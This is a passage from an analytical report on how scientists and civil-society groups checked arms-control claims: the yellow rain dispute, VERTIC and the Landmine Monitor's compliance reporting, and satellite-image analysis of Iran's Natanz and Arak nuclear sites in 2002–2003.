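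In April 1983 Meselson helped bring together 35 government and university experts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, including the State Department's chief analyst on the subject. As the meeting ended, the botanist Peter Ashton suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley heard the spots described and said they were bee faeces. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1983) presented the comparison between yellow rain and bee faeces at a scientific meeting in Detroit the next month. Later tests showed that the pollen grains in yellow rain were hollow, which is consistent with bee faeces, since bees digest the inside of a grain and excrete the shell.

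Nobody yet knew whether tropical honeybees defecated in large groups, as they would have to do to produce anything like rain. Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand in March 1984 to find out. Near Chiang Mai they watched large numbers of bees leave their nests, fly too high to be easily seen, and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within a few minutes. In April a team from the US State and Defense departments went out with Akratanakul to check, and a shower of bee feces fell on the team's doctor and interpreter.

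When the scientists showed Hmong people fresh bee faeces, most did not recognise them, and some said they were *kemi*, their word for the chemical weapon. When yellow drops fell on parts of China's Jiangsu province in 1976, villagers there also called them "yellow rain", and some believed that aircraft had sprayed poison. Chinese scientists traced the drops to bees and published their finding in 1977, but Western investigators did not hear of it until 1983.

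The scientists had obtained the yellow spots from governments and a television network, which could have refused to share them. But nobody could stop the scientists from watching bees in Thailand, and anyone who doubted them could go and watch too, which made the bee explanation very hard to dismiss.

### The toxin tests

Bees could not explain the toxins that the Minnesota laboratory and another at Rutgers University in New Jersey had reported, so the question was whether other laboratories could find them too. *Chemical warfare evidence unconvincing*, a letter to *Nature* by Ashton, Meselson and colleagues (1985), pointed out that the two university laboratories had reported toxin in all six of their samples, while the US Army's laboratory had found none in 60. If six of these 66 samples had contained toxin and the samples had been divided at random, the odds of all six going to the universities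 would have been about 1 in 91 million, so there must have been a difference between either the samples or the laboratories.

The table shows later, more complete counts, all for samples from alleged attacks in Southeast Asia. Environmental samples include leaves, powder and water.

| Laboratory | Samples tested | Samples with trichothecenes | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota and Rutgers | 7 environmental | 5 | Robinson and colleagues |
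| Minnesota | about 80 of blood and urine | nearly 40 percent | Meselson and Robinson |
| US Army | 251 environmental | 0 | Meselson and Robinson |
| Porton Down | about 50 environmental, 20 of blood, urine or tissue | 0 | Meselson and Robinson |
| Swedish defence institute | about 50 | 0 | Meselson and Robinson |

Meselson and his colleagues suspected that the samples had been contaminated in the Minnesota laboratory. It had published more than twenty papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled them in large amounts, so traces left on glassware could have got into the new samples. In a letter to Scientific American (1986), Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin set out three conditions for calling such evidence unequivocal, and argued that the American evidence met none of them. The conditions were that an independent laboratory had confirmed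 the result, that chemists had tested and disclosed proper control samples (comparable material from places or people with no alleged exposure), and that nobody had tampered with the samples.

Defenders of the accusation replied that the Army and Porton Down had tested most of their samples too late. A US Navy researcher had found that trichothecenes on a leaf react with the plant and disappear from its surface in less than a week. That could explain many of the negative results, but it makes the most important positive result harder to understand. C-168-81, a yellow powder that an aircraft had supposedly sprayed in March 1981, did not reach Minnesota until seven months later. It gave the highest reading, 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2. The Army and Porton Down then tested their own portions and found nothing. Perhaps the toxin survived for seven months and then broke down,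 but Meselson and Robinson know of no experiment showing that it would do so under those storage conditions.

Even that highest reading was low for a weapon. Tucker gives the lethal dose of swallowed T-2 as about 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man, who would have had to eat about a quarter of a kilogram of the powder to get that much. Some of the toxin may have decayed before the test, and it can also enter through the lungs or skin, but the reading is still weak evidence of a spray that killed people within hours.

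The blood tests had a different timing problem, because refugees from Laos usually gave blood weeks after the alleged attack. In 1988 Army researchers reported that T-2's main breakdown product was useful as evidence in monkeys' blood for only six hours after injection. If the positive results were real, they probably came from something more recent, such as mouldy food. Meselson had at first suggested that villagers were eating mouldy grain at the time of year when the bees were flying. Canadian investigators later found trichothecenes in 5 of 270 people in Thailand who had claimed no exposure, and Porton Down found them in Thai food crops. Watson objected that the people the Canadians sampled ate food from refrigerators and freezers, where moulds can produce T-2, so their blood was no guide to that of villagers without refrigeration. In any case, Haig was wrong to claim that these toxins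 did not occur naturally in the region, though the Army's many negative results suggest that they were not common there.

The two sides disagree about the controls. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from the Army's medical intelligence centre that tests at Minnesota had found toxin in 24 of 146 controls. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, report that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive and that every control was negative. Both accounts contain the number 146, so victims and controls may have been confused in one of them. If Meselson and Robinson are right, about 16 percent of unexposed people tested positive, and no single positive result could show that a person had been attacked. Nobody can repeat the tests to settle the matter, because the samples no longer exist.

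### What the refugees had seen

The early interviewers had made it easier to confirm an attack than to deny one. An Army medical team that visited the camps in 1979 asked its interpreters to find people who said they had witnessed chemical attacks. Its questionnaire began by asking how the person's health had been "prior to this incident". Hmong military leaders helped choose whom the Americans met, and many refugees hoped cooperating would get them asylum.

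Guillemin reviewed the records of 217 interviews. Haig had described a consistent set of symptoms pointing to trichothecenes, but only five of the accounts included all of them. Eight percent mentioned vomiting blood.

The State and Defense team, which arrived in Thailand in November 1983, questioned the same people again, separately, and looked for others who had been in the same place, steps the earlier interviewers had not taken. One man had said he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen them from the distant jungle where he was fighting, he said others had told him about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly occurred, said he had never seen any sign of one. The team also investigated 36 new reports of attacks between December 1983 and June 1984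 and found no medical confirmation of any.

In November 1985 it told Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this assessment. Meselson and his colleagues learned of it from telegrams they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

Other records show that some of the remaining evidence was weak. Haig's 1982 report cited a Laotian pilot who had defected and who "surmised" that his smoke rockets contained poison. More than a year before the report, an American Air Force pilot had questioned the defector again and concluded that this was very unlikely. The rockets may have released small metal darts.

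### Whether any attack took place

Proof that the spots were bee faeces does not rule out chemical attacks on the Hmong. Some refugees described red, green, black or white substances, and many people fell ill and died. But Meselson and Robinson also point out that no one ever recovered a chemical munition, although refugees often described rockets and collected dozens of yellow spots. They quote a retired CIA officer who said that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers his colleagues debriefed knew anything about such weapons. They conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents such as tear gas.

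Tucker, a weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute in California, called the question unresolved. As he presents it, the best argument from the accusation's defenders is that widely separated people told similar stories. Reports came from Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, and many matched intelligence on military operations. Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian expert on fungal toxins, pointed out that no known disease in the region harms people, animals and plants alike. Honeybees had lived in the region for centuries, yet the reports came only from places where communist governments were fighting rebels.

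There was no war in Jiangsu, so the episode there answers the last point. Several causes could also have produced the pattern that impressed Schiefer. Meselson accepted that some attacks with tear gas, herbicides or marking smoke might have happened, and herbicides would explain the dying crops. People under bombardment might well have blamed ordinary illness on the same aircraft. Tucker also considers an unknown incapacitating chemical, because in 1969 the US military recorded four incidents in which the North Vietnamese or Viet Cong seemed to have used one on American troops. This is possible, but it differs from Haig's accusation, and nobody has identified the chemical.

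Katz and Singer made the most ambitious attempt to revive the case. They studied 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents, collected details of 766 alleged attacks and interviewed 48 people. They sorted the evidence into twelve blocks, ranked each for reliability, and judged how strongly each supported three explanations. Intentional attack scored an average of 7.64 out of 10, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins in all three countries, but could not identify the substance, the motive or the people responsible.

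They disclosed their judgments, so anyone can substitute others. They had first tried the method on a Soviet anthrax outbreak, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law and Order*, and reported that it worked. Those cases have known answers, which makes it easier to assign the right scores. The article discloses that Katz was a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office at the time.

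The scoring has two larger faults. First, several of the blocks, including the interviews, the attack data and the comparison of symptoms between countries, depend heavily on the same refugee accounts, so counting them separately makes one doubtful source look like several good ones. Second, Katz and Singer score natural causes and fabrication as competing explanations, when the critics' explanation combines bees, disease, battle injuries, rumour and laboratory error.

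They also trust the interviews from before 1983 more than the later ones, because by 1983 refugees knew they could gain by claiming to be victims. But only the later interviewers checked the stories. Katz and Singer found that more than 60 percent of the attack reports from 1979 to 1982 matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flights. In a war zone with frequent flights, many randomly chosen dates would match too. And when the State and Defense team asked three neighbouring families to date one attack, their answers differed by up to four months.

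The Soviet Union very probably did not supply trichothecenes for a campaign of hundreds of attacks. Isolated use of some other chemical is harder to rule out, and the evidence that might have settled the question is gone.

### What Washington withdrew

The US government has never withdrawn the accusation about Laos and Cambodia. The administration repeated it in its reports on Soviet treaty compliance, including the 1987 report, even though the Army's chemists and the team in Thailand had both failed to confirm it by then. Robert Gates, whom President Bush had nominated to head the CIA, did admit at his 1991 Senate confirmation hearing that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been "false". In 1994 three Army scientists called the yellow rain investigation a prime example of how not to investigate such allegations, but they were giving a technical assessment,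 not retracting the accusation.

Much of the evidence against the accusation came from inside governments. Porton Down found the pollen, the Army failed to find the toxins, and a team of American officials discredited the interviews. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this. The outsiders explained the pollen and published findings that officials had kept quiet. Britain, for example, publicly supported the accusation in 1982 and did not disclose Porton Down's negative results until May 1986. Meselson and his colleagues changed what most experts believed, but not the official American position.

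### The Harvard Sussex Program and the chemical weapons treaty

Meselson's main partner in this work was Julian Perry Robinson, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons at the University of Sussex in England. In 1990 they founded the Harvard Sussex Program to bring research on these weapons to policymakers. Governments were then negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons.

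According to the University of Sussex's *Countering the Spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the programme kept what many considered the world's largest open archive on the subject, published the field's journal of record, and held seminars where officials and scholars met. Its funders since 1993 have included the MacArthur, Carnegie and Sloan foundations and the foreign ministries of Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Portugal. The programme was therefore independent of the American government, which it had contradicted, but not of all governments.

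Much of its later work concerned the *general purpose criterion*, the treaty's rule for what counts as a chemical weapon. The rule covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, rather than a fixed list. Each counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. For example, the treaty allows chlorine for purifying water but treats it as a chemical weapon when it is put in a shell.

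The treaty's schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors routinely check. They name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. T-2 is not listed, but a country that made it, or an entirely new poison, for use in war would still break the treaty. The drawback of banning chemicals by purpose is that inspectors find intent harder to establish than the presence of a chemical.

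There is little evidence that the Harvard Sussex Program shaped this definition. A participant in the original work on the treaty calls the criterion one of the negotiators' key achievements in a blog post from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2022). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already defined its ban by purpose in much the same way, eighteen years before the programme existed. Robinson did explain and defend the rule once it was in the treaty. He recorded a teaching video about it with Simon Whitby, *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the General Purpose Criterion* (2000). In 2018 his colleague Caitríona McLeish was still urging governments at a review conference to reaffirm the treaty's "core understandings" (*Statement of Dr. Catriona McLeish*, 2018).

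The best direct testimony to the programme's influence on the negotiations comes from an official whose name the University of Sussex removed before publication. The official said the programme provided information and argument that "helped sustain UK work in negotiating and implementing" the convention, but did not point to any clause it had affected. The university had solicited such evidence for a national assessment of British research, so it had every reason to choose the most flattering words. The same document contains a more specific claim about a later dispute over chemicals meant to knock people out, which some governments wanted to allow for law enforcement. An official said the programme's work had led "indirectly" to a British minister's 2013 statement clarifying the country's policy.

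Yellow rain itself is plausibly connected to the treaty's rules for investigating alleged attacks. Laos and Vietnam had refused to let a United Nations team visit the sites, and in 1982 the team reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them. The treaty gives inspectors the right to enter affected areas, take samples and interview people who may have been exposed. It also provides for a network of approved laboratories, a safeguard that the Minnesota tests had lacked and that mattered in later work on nerve agents. A government official told the University of Sussex that the research on yellow rain had "helped underscore the need" for such investigations, but added that they had long been a British objective.

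## VERTIC and the Landmine Monitor: civil society checking treaties

The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997, has no inspectorate, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members report on themselves once a year, and a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation through the UN secretary-general. The Landmine Monitor, a research project run by the ban's own campaigners, does much of the remaining work of checking compliance.

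The Landmine Monitor and VERTIC, a London charity, made checking agreements their permanent job, whereas the seismologists and the yellow rain scientists each took on a particular dispute.

### VERTIC and national treaty law

The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) opened in 1986. It says it supports the development, implementation and verification of international agreements. It studies how inspectors could check a government's claims, and it helps governments write the national laws that treaties require. Treaties bind states, so a prosecutor usually needs a domestic law to charge a person. Landmine campaigners count more than 50 members of the mine treaty that still lack adequate laws. NGO Explorer's *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)* lists 22 countries of operation and a latest annual income of about £1.7 million.

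VERTIC's influence on legislation ought to be easier to document than a shift in opinion, because new laws are public. But a government that asks for help with a bill has usually already decided to pass one, so VERTIC probably affects the quality of a law more than whether it passes. VERTIC also needs that government's cooperation and would find it awkward to accuse it of cheating, whereas the Landmine Monitor accuses governments by name every year.

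### How the Monitor compiles its report

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The network shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams, and created the Landmine Monitor in June 1998. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land.

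The International Campaign to Ban Landmines worked on its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) from January to November. A dozen editors, divided into policy, impact and funding teams, worked with more than a dozen researchers who together cover over 30 countries.

Much of the evidence comes from public records. India has not joined the treaty, but its ordnance manufacturer's tenders appear on a public website, where the researchers found some from 2016 to 2023 for components of antipersonnel mines. The researchers also reported that the tenders from late 2024 and early 2025 included none of the parts that a factory has to order far ahead.

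They also write to governments. South Korea, another non-member, answered a questionnaire in 2012, which the Monitor cites as its source for the 4,000 mines that the company Hanwha made in 2011. World Without War, a South Korean group, later filed official information requests, and the defence ministry replied that no company had made any mines from 2020 to 2023. In 2025 the ministry did not answer. By then another company had displayed artillery-delivered mines at an arms fair, and a government budget scheduled mass production of them for 2030–2031. The Monitor now lists South Korea as one of four countries that appear to be making or developing mines.

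For treaty members, the researchers compare each annual declaration with earlier ones. Members may keep a limited number of mines for training deminers. Sri Lanka reported 7,339 of them in 2023 and then used 2,304, which should have left 5,035, but it declared 6,121. The Monitor suggests that Sri Lanka may have acquired more without reporting them. A clerical error would produce the same discrepancy, and the Monitor also makes errors. It names Oman as a country that has never reported using any of its training mines, but its own table shows that Oman used 30 in 2024.

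A committee from five organisations, including Human Rights Watch, reviews the text, and the Monitor invites governments to send corrections. The 2025 edition came out on 1 December, the first day of the members' annual meeting (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025). Diplomats from the countries it criticised were then gathering in Geneva to discuss the treaty.

### The Izium entry

Russian forces held the Ukrainian city of Izium from April to September 2022. Soon after they left, Human Rights Watch researchers spent three weeks in the district and interviewed more than 100 people. On 31 January 2023 the organisation reported that rockets, each carrying 312 small plastic antipersonnel mines, had landed near Russian military facilities in and around the city during the occupation. It said the mines had killed or injured at least 11 civilians, and it held Ukraine, a member of the treaty,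 responsible.

Both armies stock the PFM-1 mine, so finding one does not show who fired it. These mines were fired at Russian positions, which suggested Ukraine was responsible, since Russia had little reason to mine its own positions. Better evidence appeared in May 2023, when someone clearing explosives in the Kharkiv region posted photographs of spent rockets. One warhead section had the Ukrainian word for "from" handwritten on it, along with a second word connected with an organisation in Kyiv. In August 2022, the apparent head of a Kyiv charity that had donated to the war effort had posted a picture of the same section, showing the same handwriting and factory markings.

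Ukraine's foreign ministry promised on the day of the first report that the authorities would study it. In March 2023 a UN commission of inquiry found that Ukrainian forces had likely used such mines in Izium. In June 2024 Ukraine told the other treaty members that its security service had opened a criminal investigation into "unidentified military personnel", and gave a case number. The treaty's compliance committee thanked Ukraine for its engagement and hoped to resolve the matter that year. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Ukraine gave no update at the meetings that followed.

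Human Rights Watch discovered all of this, not the Monitor. Because Human Rights Watch also sits on the Monitor's review committee, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The UN commission is a better check. The campaign helped by continuing to press the issue. Its representatives questioned the Ukrainian delegation in 2024, and the Monitor kept the unfinished investigation on record. The publicity led the government, which depended on Western support, to make a promise and then provide a case number, but it did not lead to a finding in nearly three years.

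The Monitor was more cautious about Cambodia. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines that had injured Thai soldiers on the two countries' border, and sent the campaign a copy of its submission to the treaty's compliance committee. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and on its own side of the border. A British specialist told Reuters that the mines in the photographs had been in the ground for a few months at most. The Monitor reported all of this but called the charge an allegation.

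### What the figures measure

The treaty required its members to destroy their stockpiled mines, and 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million, according mainly to their own declarations. Monitoring may have led some members to destroy their mines faster. Greece missed its 2008 deadline, then cut its stock from about 1.57 million mines in 2013 to 261,347 in 2024 while the campaigners kept listing it as in violation. They also listed Ukraine, which missed its 2010 deadline, but it has declared the same 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020.

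The figures for non-members are much less certain. The Monitor put their combined stocks at about 160 million landmines in 1999 and now thinks the total may be below 50 million. It had estimated that China alone held 110 million, but in 2014 China told it that the figure was "less than" five million. If the 1999 total included the old Chinese estimate, that revision explains most of the apparent fall, and nobody outside China can check the new Chinese figure.

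Members report inconsistently. The 2025 edition gives no overall rate for the latest declarations because the UN's online database had technical problems that September. But of the 38 members that keep fewer than 1,000 training mines, 15 had no public declaration for 2024 by August 2025, four months after the deadline. Djibouti last declared its training mines for 2004, and Tuvalu's first report has been due since August 2012. Naming a government every year evidently does not make it report. Yet members have agreed to a plan, described by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, that uses these declarations as the main evidence of progress until 2029.

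The Monitor has less influence over clearance, which depends on deminers and on money from donors and affected countries, who spent $1.07 billion in 2024. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 32 members that have cleared every known minefield, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The Monitor makes the totals harder to misread. Members "released" 1,115 square kilometres of suspected land in 2024, but they struck off 80 percent of it after a survey, without any clearance.

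The Monitor's 2026 edition recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2025, up from 6,279 the year before and the most since 2020. The Associated Press reported 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people were returning home to contaminated land (*Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, The New Indian Express, 2026). These totals reflect wars and refugee movements, so they don't measure whether monitoring works. The Monitor deserves credit mainly for the existence of comparable public figures.

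### The monitor as campaigner

Everyone who edits the Monitor works for a movement that wants the ban to succeed. Human Rights Watch (2025) announced the 2025 edition's findings and, in the same release, told governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the countries that were leaving the treaty. A reader could fairly suspect that the researchers favor findings that help the campaign.

The 2025 Landmine Monitor does not go easy on the treaty's members, however, as one would expect if its researchers were shading the facts to protect the treaty. It gives several pages to Ukraine, including at least nine separate indications of new use or production in 2024 and 2025, even though Ukraine had suffered an invasion and its violations weaken the campaign's case. The Monitor also cites a source for nearly every claim, so a government that disagrees can say which source is wrong. Its bias shows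 more in emphasis, with one paragraph on the security case made by the departing countries' defence ministers and about two pages on the people who deplored the decision to leave.

The Monitor's funding also raises a worry about its independence. Nine governments and the Holy See paid for the 2025 edition, along with private donors, and all the governments except the United States were treaty members whose compliance the Monitor assesses. The American money could fund only research on subjects such as casualties and clearance, not the policy chapter. That chapter criticises the United States for sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, contrary to US policy. Several mine-clearance charities, which depend heavily on government grants, also condemned the transfer. These criticisms don't prove that donors never influence an entry, but being the largest donor to mine clearance did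 not protect the United States in this case.

The objection about coverage is harder to answer, because the Monitor does not send researchers into war zones and so has the least information about the places where armies lay the most mines. It admits that nobody can systematically document or attribute new mine use in Ukraine while the fighting continues. Almost a quarter of Ukraine may be contaminated, yet the Monitor recorded 293 casualties there in 2024, fewer than half as many as in Afghanistan. Evacuation may explain part of the difference, and missing records probably explain some of the rest. In Myanmar, media close to the army and media close to the rebels each report the other side's mines, and few incidents appear in both. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (June 2026) relied on a single source for Myanmar until fuller records arrived.

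Combatants fill some of the gap themselves. Soldiers in Ukraine post videos of drones dropping mines, and armed groups in Myanmar photograph the mines they capture from the army, which gave researchers more than 60 recorded instances between January 2022 and September 2025. These images are good evidence that an army has mines, and often that it uses them, but weak evidence of how many. The count may also rise only because more people are filming.

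### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later Finland announced that it planned to leave too. The treaty requires six months' notice, and all five gave it. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

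The campaigners had strong evidence from three of the countries' own militaries. Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said that far more efficient weapons existed. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country did not currently need to leave, three months before his minister recommended leaving. Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as a critical capability. The Monitor presented all three statements together. More than 80,000 people signed a petition, 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement about the renewed danger from mines, and at least 22 member states expressed concern, but none of the five governments reversed its decision.

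Better monitoring would have made no difference, because the five withdrew openly. They had voted for the UN's yearly resolution supporting the treaty and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, but then decided they no longer wanted to be bound, said so and followed the exit procedure. Publicity works on governments that want to be seen as keeping their commitments, so it has much less effect on one that publicly renounces them. Groups that grade AI companies against the companies' own promises face the same problem, because the companies can rewrite those promises. Campaigners could dispute the military reasoning only to a limited extent, since Finland did not publish the review behind its decision.

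Monitoring may have helped make secret cheating so unattractive that governments chose to leave openly, though these democracies would probably have followed the legal route anyway. Ukraine could not, because the treaty bars a country at war from leaving. In July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended instead, but Canada, the UN and legal experts have said, either publicly or to Global Rift, that the treaty cannot be suspended, and Ukraine formally remains a member.

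Lebanon joined the treaty in May 2026, bringing the membership to 162. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines again, and Finland had 15,509 training mines when it left, more than any other member. The five countries that left the treaty no longer have to file annual declarations, so the Monitor will have to track them as it tracks India and South Korea, through tenders, budgets and letters to ministries that may not answer.

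## Satellite images of Iran's Natanz and Arak sites, 2002–2003

In 2002, Iran could legally build a nuclear plant for years without showing it to anyone, because its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not require it to admit inspectors until six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran was building two plants, near the towns of Natanz and Arak. The public first heard of them from an exiled opposition group and first saw them in commercial satellite images that a Washington research group had bought.

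### From the announcement to the inspection

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran named both sites at a press conference in Washington. In 2015 Jeffrey Lewis and his team debunked another of the group's claims, about a Tehran basement. The council gave a fuller account of Natanz and Arak in December 2002, in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime*. It said the Natanz site lay off the old highway from Kashan, about 40 kilometres southeast of the city, and that officials were disguising it as a project to hold back the desert. The site had two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, 8 metres underground and protected by 2.5 metres of concrete. At Arak, the council said, Iran was building a heavy water plant under the name of a front company. The council had added details since August, so the December account does not show how much it knew in August.

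The Institute for Science and International Security, a small group led by the physicist David Albright, searched for the sites in the archive of DigitalGlobe, an American satellite company. Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein explain in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003) that they searched with only "crude geographical information" from the opposition group. They found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002. The institute bought the pictures of both sites for a longer project on Iran's nuclear infrastructure, but did not name the project's funders (Institute for Science and International Security, 2002).

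On 12 December 2002, CNN broadcast the pictures, and the Institute for Science and International Security published its report, Albright and Hinderstein's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002). President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz plant in a televised speech on 9 February 2003, according to the Institute. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, toured the plant during a visit that the Arms Control Association (2003) dates to 21–22 February. The IAEA officials saw about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a pilot plant, and parts for another 1,000.

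### How the analysts read the pictures

Arak was the easier site to identify. Heavy water is water with a high share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and one type of nuclear reactor needs it to slow neutrons. The opposition group described a process in which water and hydrogen sulphide gas pass each other in tall hot and cold towers, and deuterium gradually collects in the water. The group said the towers at Arak were 48 metres high. The Institute could compare the site with heavy water plants in other countries, and Hinderstein told CNN (2002) that it looked very similar to them.

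Iran had no known use for so much heavy water. The reactor under construction at Bushehr did not use it, and the country's research reactors used little or none. Albright and Hinderstein suspected that Iran meant to build a heavy water reactor, but they could not find one. The US State Department said such a reactor could produce plutonium for weapons.

Identifying the Natanz site required more inference. According to the Institute, the opposition group had said that Natanz would make fuel for reactors, but Albright and Hinderstein thought this unlikely. They judged in December that the site "possibly" held a uranium enrichment plant, most likely one that used gas centrifuges. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Each gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, enriches uranium only slightly, so a large plant links thousands of them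 and needs a lot of floor space.

The two main halls offered that space, and Iran was burying them. Lewis explains in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* that the usual method is cut-and-cover, in which a crew digs a large hole, puts up the building inside it and covers it with earth. DigitalGlobe's September picture showed the halls while their thick walls were still visible from above. When the company took another picture the following February, a roof covered most of a smaller service building beside them, and an access road was largely underground. If the opposition group had made its announcement a few years later, the Institute might have seen little more than flat ground and some outbuildings, unless the archive held an older picture.

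Other details suggested that Iran expected an air attack. The vehicle entrance, for example, seemed shaped to protect the plant from a direct hit. Above ground, a separate fence enclosed six large buildings with no skylights or roof exhausts, and each pair of buildings had its own air-conditioning system. In March 2003 Albright and Hinderstein identified these buildings as the place where Iran assembled and tested its centrifuges.

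None of these features is unique to an enrichment plant, since a weapons factory might also have thick walls, a fence and a buried hall. The combination fitted enrichment better than making reactor fuel, but the analysts also relied on unnamed "other sources". By March they could also use what the IAEA officials had seen inside the buildings. Their more cautious December report is therefore a better guide to what an outsider could learn from the pictures, though it did not rely on them alone.

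The pictures were more useful for estimating the size of the plant. Each hall measured about 190 by 170 metres, which gives a combined area of

2 × 190 × 170 = 64,600 square metres

This was over a quarter more than the opposition group's figures implied. Allowing roughly one square metre for each machine, Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 centrifuges. They assumed that each would perform up to 5 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, per year:

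50,000 × 5 = 250,000 SWU per year

Iran said it wanted nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts, which would need about 600,000 SWU per year. The plant was not too big for a civilian programme of that size, and the analysts acknowledged that this supported Iran's explanation. But they calculated that 4 percent of the plant's capacity, or 10,000 SWU per year, would produce enough highly enriched uranium for three nuclear weapons a year.

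Press reports at the time put the planned number of centrifuges at 5,000, a tenth of the Institute's estimate. If each machine performed as the Institute assumed, even that smaller plant could have performed 25,000 SWU per year, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the military concern. The concern would be weaker if the machines were also much less efficient than assumed, and satellite images could not show how well a centrifuge worked.

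The satellite images could not show how many centrifuges Iran had, or whether it planned to make reactor fuel or bombs. Albright and Hinderstein warned that a country able to build Natanz could also equip a secret plant with several thousand centrifuges. They left many of the smaller buildings at Natanz, and several underground structures, unidentified. The images also did not prove a violation, since Iran did not yet have to open either site to inspectors.

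### What governments and inspectors already knew

Natanz supports only part of what the Institute has claimed for this kind of work. *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation* (2018), by Albright and two colleagues, says that groups like theirs had affected government policy and helped the IAEA build its case for inspecting suspect sites.

ElBaradei had arranged to visit both sites before the Institute's pictures appeared, so the pictures could not have prompted the IAEA's decision to go. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, Iran asked to postpone his December trip just before the Institute published its report. Iran had also told the IAEA in September that it was building new facilities as part of a programme to make its own nuclear fuel. "This is not a surprise to us," ElBaradei said the day after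 the broadcast. The opposition group's announcement in August may have prompted the decision, but it is unclear when the IAEA first made it.

American intelligence agencies very probably knew about the sites too, though the evidence is indirect. US officials confirmed to CNN what the pictures showed. On 13 December, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said Iran clearly meant to "harden and bury" the Natanz plant and had probably never intended to declare it. He is unlikely to have been so definite if his government had learned about the plant from television the night before. But this evidence does not show whether the agencies had found the sites before the opposition group named them.

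Publication coincided with a change in what the US government would say in public. In August another State Department spokesman had refused to discuss the opposition group's claims because they involved intelligence matters. Four months later, with commercial pictures on television, Boucher discussed the same two sites in detail. The pictures allowed officials to do this without revealing anything from their own satellites. But officials may already have decided to go public, and some of them may have been among the "confidential sources" the Institute cited. If so, the Institute helped them carry out that decision.

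Publication may also have put pressure on Iran. Its government denied having any "hidden atomic activities" but acknowledged that both sites were nuclear. It had already postponed ElBaradei's visit more than once, and another delay would have looked much worse after millions of people had seen the pictures, which may have helped keep the February visit on schedule. Khatami's speech is weaker evidence of the Institute's influence, because the inspectors' imminent arrival gave him good reason to speak beforehand.

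The pictures did not persuade Russia to stop building the Bushehr reactor, although Boucher argued that the new evidence should. The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003) quotes the Russian atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, as replying that there was "no proof they have violated anything". On 25 December, on a visit to Tehran, Rumyantsev agreed to speed up the work.

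Accounts also differ on who deserves credit for finding the sites. The National Council of Resistance of Iran claims that its press conference ended the secrecy. CNN credited Albright's group with first identifying the photographs. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, presented the pictures as State Department evidence and did not mention Albright's group. Albright and Hinderstein wrote that the opposition group was the first to reveal Natanz publicly. Albright's group published the first pictures and corrected the opposition group's description of the plant. The opposition group wanted to discredit the Iranian government and was wrong about the Tehran basement in 2015, but the locations it gave in 2002 were correct.

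### Buildings in Iraq, Syria, Myanmar and Tehran

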